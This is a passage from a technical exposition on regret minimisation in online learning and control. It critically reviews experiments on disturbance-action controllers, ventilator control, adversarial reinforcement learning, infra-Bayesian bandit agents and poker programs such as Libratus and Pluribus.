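Unlike external regret, though, value regret accounts for the opponent's reactions, as long as a hypothesis describes them. Suppose an episode consists of 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and the state records the learner's last move. "The opponent copies my last move" is then one of the robust MDPs in Appel and Kosoy's theorem. The best policy under this hypothesis cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the last, for a total of 302. A learner with sublinear value regret must therefore learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat, whereas a learner with low external regret would have to learn to defect.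 Learning to cooperate may be slow, since the bound becomes informative only after about 160,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

This works only for reactions within an episode. If the opponent reacts to what happened in earlier episodes, the theorem treats its behaviour as arbitrary choices from the credal sets. The theorems also assume that damage ends with the episode or, in a bandit problem, with the round. With the two-button machine, even value regret grows linearly with the length of the game, because an owner who knew the buttons could guarantee no loss.

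## Experiments in simulation, on hardware and against human players

A regret bound covers every sequence of losses or disturbances that meets its assumptions, but an experiment can test only a few. Experiments can therefore refute a bound or reveal a bug in the program, but cannot confirm the bound. For example, follow the leader would look at least as safe as Hedge in an experiment with only random losses, but an adversary can make follow the leader lose in almost every round.

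The game also has to be long enough to show whether the learner improves. A regret of 22 after 500 rounds is close to √500, but a learner that falls behind by 0.045 in every round and never improves would have about the same regret. After a million rounds, that learner's regret would be about 45,000, while regret that grows as the square root of the number of rounds would be about 1,000.

### Simulated linear systems

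The usual baseline in simulated tests is Agarwal and colleagues' disturbance-action method, which learns how to respond to recent disturbances. *Steady-state Based Approach to Online Non-stochastic Control* (Hebbar, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a learner that keeps one linear controller, with a constant offset, for a whole batch of rounds. At the end of each batch, the learner takes the total cost that each controller's steady state would have had so far, adds a random term, and picks the controller with the lowest result.

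The test system had three state variables and two inputs. Each of the 50 runs lasted 500 rounds. In every round, the experimenters drew the disturbance from a uniform distribution and also drew a random target for the state and random penalties for missing it. Their learner had a lower average total cost than the disturbance-action method. It also needed less computing time overall because it updated only once per batch, although each update searched 100 candidate gains.

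The costs and disturbances in this test were independent draws from fixed distributions, so nothing was adversarial and the expected cost was the same quadratic function in every round. The standard controller for that case is the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR), with an offset to aim at the average target. The comparison included no classical controller, and adding this one would have shown how much there was to gain from learning. The system was also easy to control, since at most a third of the state is left after each round even without any control.

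Hebbar and colleagues take the lower cost as a sign that their benchmark is good. The benchmark contains every resting state that a stable linear controller with an offset can hold, which they describe as a much richer set than the states that constant inputs can hold. But a system at rest under feedback receives a constant input, and if the system is stable, the same constant input would hold it there without feedback. For example, if the next state is x′ = 0.5x + u, the controller u = 0.25x + 1 holds the system at x = 4 with an input of 2, and a constant input of 2 also holds it there. The benchmark is richer only if the designer limits the offset but not the total input, so richness may not explain the lower cost.

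In *Adaptive Online Non-stochastic Control*, Mhaisen and Iosifidis (2023) chose their sequences by hand instead of drawing them at random. They compared the original disturbance-action learner with a version that learns faster when the costs are small.

- With constant costs and disturbances ten times smaller than the allowed maximum, the new version reduced average regret by roughly the same factor.
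- With both held constant at the maximum, its regret was up to 3.9 times that of the original.
- When the costs changed sign every 1,000 rounds, the two were about equal.

The second case, which they call the worst case, is the worst only in size. Its cost and disturbance never change, which makes them easy to predict, whereas the proofs that regret must grow as √T use unpredictable coin tosses.

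An earlier set of experiments did include LQR. In *Online Nonstochastic Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Ghai, Gupta and colleagues (2023) tested a learner whose only feedback is the costs it incurs. They used one system with two state variables and one input, and another with ten state variables and five inputs, both with sine-wave disturbances. On the small system, their learner did about as well as an earlier bandit method. On the large one, it did better than LQR, while they could not get the earlier method to learn at all.

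Sine waves favour any method that remembers past disturbances, because each value of a sine wave is a fixed combination of the two before it. With a period of six rounds, for example, the disturbance can run 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and so on, and each value equals the last one minus the one before that. In the system x′ = x + u + w, the input

u_t = −x_t − w_{t−1} + w_{t−2}

then cancels every disturbance exactly and keeps the state at 0. LQR responds only to the current state, so it cannot do this. The experiment shows that memory helps against a regular disturbance, which is useful to know, but an adversary would avoid being so regular.

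### Simulated robots and a rotating scanner

Ghai and colleagues also tried their method on three simulated walking robots, called Hopper, Walker and Ant. A learner with no model of the robot cannot calculate the disturbance, so they proposed three substitutes:

1. how the error in the learner's cost prediction changes with its action;
2. the errors in its predictions of several other quantities, such as the robot's coordinates;
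3. the difference between the state the robot reached and the state a simulator predicted.

Ghai and colleagues added a module that responds to these signals to DDPG, a standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, and shifted the state at every step by random noise between −0.1 and 0.1. Averaged over 25 runs, the second and third signals did relatively well against DDPG alone. The first did not, probably because it is too noisy. These comparisons used the best version of each method, and Ghai and colleagues say that an improvement is not guaranteed in realistic problems. Their regret theorem covers only linear systems, and these robots are nonlinear, so the experiment tests whether the method is useful but does not test the theorem.

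*Predictive Online Disturbance-Action Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Jiang, Li and Xie, September 2026) presents a more practical simulation, in which a learner controls the motor that turns a laser scanner on a moving platform. The scanner should spend more time facing directions that help the platform locate itself, but still cover its surroundings. The learner extends the disturbance-action method with forecasts of the cost over the next eight steps. The paper compares it with turning the scanner at a constant speed and with *model predictive control*, which plans several steps ahead, applies the first step and then plans again.

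Each table cell gives the error in the platform's estimated position and, in brackets, the number of half-metre cubes scanned every five seconds. The scenes come from a recorded data set.

| Scene | Constant speed | Model predictive control | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTU | 5.21 (67,574) | 5.09 (70,474) | 3.24 (74,851) |
| KTH | 6.20 (37,148) | 6.41 (61,541) | 6.22 (42,999) |
| TUHH | 8.74 (41,013) | 7.85 (97,670) | 6.21 (42,344) |

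The new method was best on both measures in the first scene. In the second, its position error was about the same as at constant speed. In the third, its error was 21% lower than that of model predictive control, but it scanned 57% fewer cubes. The new method also took 23% less computing time per step than model predictive control. Because Jiang and colleagues did not test the disturbance-action method without forecasts, the results do not show which part of their method helped. The disturbances were ordinary motor and measurement errors, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the cost functions did not satisfy their theorem's convexity assumption.

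None of these four papers compares its learner with an H∞ controller, the classical worst-case design for adversarial disturbances, so they give no evidence on whether a regret-minimising learner handles such disturbances better or worse.

### A ventilator with an artificial lung

A medical ventilator has to make the pressure in a patient's airway follow a prescribed curve. The industry standard is *PID control*, which sets the valves according to the current pressure error, the sum of past errors and how fast the error is changing. No single PID setting suits every patient, because lungs differ in how strongly they resist airflow and how easily they stretch.

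Suo, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Mechanical Ventilation Control*, tested neural-network controllers on a physical ventilator. They trained a simulator on data they had collected from an artificial lung, then trained the controllers on the simulator. The method outperformed popular reinforcement-learning algorithms and controlled the physical ventilator more accurately and robustly than PID. They also report that a learned controller generalized across different lungs much more readily than PID controllers did.

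The ventilator improvement came from controllers trained in advance on a learned simulator. It is good evidence for learned simulators but little evidence for learners with regret bounds, even though some of the ventilator researchers also developed regret-minimising control, and Mhaisen and Iosifidis cite the ventilator as an application of nonstochastic control. The experiment also did not test the controllers against an adversary, because an artificial lung responds passively to the air it receives.

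### Training against a learned adversary

Another use of worst-case reasoning is to train the opponent as well. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trained a simulated robot together with an adversary that could push parts of its body, such as its feet. The adversary's reward was the negative of the robot's. The two took turns training, each against the current version of the other. On five simulated tasks, the resulting policies coped better with changes in mass and friction than policies trained by the same algorithm without an adversary, and they also performed better when the robot was not pushed.

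Later experiments were less favourable. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) found that training against a single adversary did not reliably protect a robot from changes in its dynamics, and that new adversaries could still exploit the trained policy badly. Rock-paper-scissors illustrates why, since a learner that trains only against rock will learn to play paper and then lose to scissors. Drawing the opponent at random from a population of adversaries made the policies more robust, but the results were only comparable to those of *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulator's physical properties at random and has no opponent.

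Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) studied the linear case in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* and found that a poor initial controller can also make training unstable. In the earlier H∞ example, training without an adversary produces a gain of 0.618, which lets a steady push cause up to 3.62 of cost per unit of disturbance energy. If the adversary is penalized only 3 per unit, every extra unit increases its net reward, so it pushes harder without limit and has no best strategy to learn. If training starts from a gain of 0.823, the push can cause at most 2.48 per unit, which is less than the penalty, so the adversary no longer benefits from pushing ever harder.

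A learned adversary can also test a finished controller. In *Generating Adversarial Disturbances for Controller Verification* (Ghai, Snyder and colleagues, 2021), an online learner searches for harmful disturbances while observing only the controller's inputs. One target was a drone autopilot in simulated wind. The learner's disturbances did more damage than several alternatives, including disturbances derived from H∞ theory. The method is a harder test than sine waves or random noise, but it gives only a lower bound on the worst case, since a better search might find something worse.

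### Agents that maximise the worst expected reward

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small agent that maximises its worst-case expected reward. The agent is based on *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory in which hypotheses can be sets of probability distributions, much like credal sets. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent keeps a record of what its plan would have earned in those outcomes. The record is meant to stop it from abandoning a plan halfway, as the agent in the urn example did when it sold back its bet.

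The experiments, from May 2026, use problems without a changing state. In one, the learner chooses between two arms. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change in every round for unknown reasons. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one pair of probabilities, so some of them picked arm 1 and could average only 0.3. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pick arm 2.

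A comparison with Exp3, which makes no assumption about how the probabilities change, would have been more relevant. Over 10,000 rounds, the infra-Bayesian agent guarantees an expected total of 4,000. Exp3's regret bound for two arms is 167, so it guarantees at least 3,833. If arm 1 pays 0.7 throughout and arm 2 pays 0.4, the infra-Bayesian agent still earns 4,000, but Exp3 earns at least 6,833. Aryal and colleagues defend ignoring arm 1's record on the grounds that an adversary might be setting a trap, but Exp3 also protects against that trap, with a guarantee only 167 lower.

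In their main experiment, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a "risky" world, the better-looking arm is a real trap because it also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The reported regrets imply that this chance was 1% per pull and that each run lasted 100 rounds. The table gives the median regret.

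| Agent | 99% of worlds risky | 1% of worlds risky |
|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 39.6 |
| Bayesian with the correct prior | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Bayesian who believes 1% are risky | 609.6 | 0.4 (prior correct) |

Each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to regret on average, so in a typical risky world the infra-Bayesian agent pulled it once and then stopped. In a typical safe world, its regret of 39.6 means it chose the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds. This caution made its regret about a hundred times that of a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. A second type of Bayesian agent, which explores by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from its beliefs, did about as badly as the first type when its prior was wrong.

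The large failure in the table depends on how wrong that prior was. A Bayesian that knows which arm looks better and assigns probability q to the world being risky expects 0.7 − 10q from that arm and 0.3 from the other, so it avoids the trap whenever q is above 0.04. An agent that gave the two kinds of world equal chances would have avoided it about as well as the infra-Bayesian agent did. The experiment shows that a confident false belief is dangerous, but it doesn't show that Bayesian learning fails in general.

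Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on a version of *Newcomb's problem*. A predictor puts 10 in one box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. A second box always holds 1. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α. One box is therefore better when α exceeds 0.55, and the agent chose correctly on both sides of this threshold. But the agent was given α and all the payoffs, so the experiment did not test learning or caution under uncertainty. Any method that let the prediction depend on the policy and maximised ordinary expected reward would have given the same answer.

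The program works with few outcomes and small sets of hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues say that their regret bounds are still linear. Appel and Kosoy's sublinear guarantees apply to different algorithms, which these experiments did not test.

### Poker against professionals

Poker tests a different part of the theory, because the rules are known but the opponents are people whose strategies nobody has modelled. The strongest poker programs relied on *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007).

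CFR runs a separate learner for every situation a player can distinguish, based on the player's own cards, the cards on the table and all the bets so far. In each practice round, every learner calculates how much more each action would have earned there than its current mix of actions. It multiplies this difference by the probability that the situation would arise if the player always chose the actions leading to it, and adds the result to a running total for that action. It then plays each action with probability proportional to its total, treating negative totals as zero. If the totals are 6 for calling, 2 for raising and −3 for folding, it calls three-quarters of the time and raises the rest of the time.

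CFR still works when the opponent affects which situations arise, unlike a separate copy of Hedge in each state of a Markov game. A poker player who remembers the whole hand can reach a given situation by only one sequence of their own actions, so the comparison strategy's contribution to the probability of reaching it stays fixed. Only the opponent's contribution changes, and CFR includes it in the regrets. Low regret in every situation then implies low regret overall. CFR needs a separate learner for every history of play. It must also calculate what would have followed the actions it did not take, which is possible because the program has the rules of the game and plays both sides.

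In two-player poker, the average strategies of two such learners therefore approach a Nash equilibrium. If the players alternate seats, an equilibrium strategy guarantees an average result of at least 0 against anyone. Anything the program wins beyond that comes from its opponents' mistakes. Value regret uses the same kind of guarantee as its benchmark.

In January 2017, the program Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals (Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker*, 2018). It beat all four, winning an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. Libratus had computed a strategy for a simplified version of the game by self-play, and it worked out finer details during each hand. Overnight, it repaired weaknesses in its strategy by calculating replies to bet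 sizes that the professionals had used and the strategy had not covered. It did not model individual players.

The same researchers described Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (2019). Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025. This result is less certain than Libratus's and has less theoretical support. With more than two players, self-play is not guaranteed to lead to an equilibrium, and even an equilibrium strategy can lose if several opponents depart from it together.

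Beating professionals does not show how a program would do against its worst opponent. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2017) describes a simple method of searching for such opponents. The method won more than 0.75 big blinds per hand from several competition programs, and a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. These programs were therefore far from equilibrium, even though they played well against each other.

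For a smaller version of the game, with fixed bet sizes, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) computed a strategy with a variant of CFR in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*. They then calculated exactly how much the best possible reply would win against it, which was less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand on average. Unlike a match result, this limit applies to every possible opponent.
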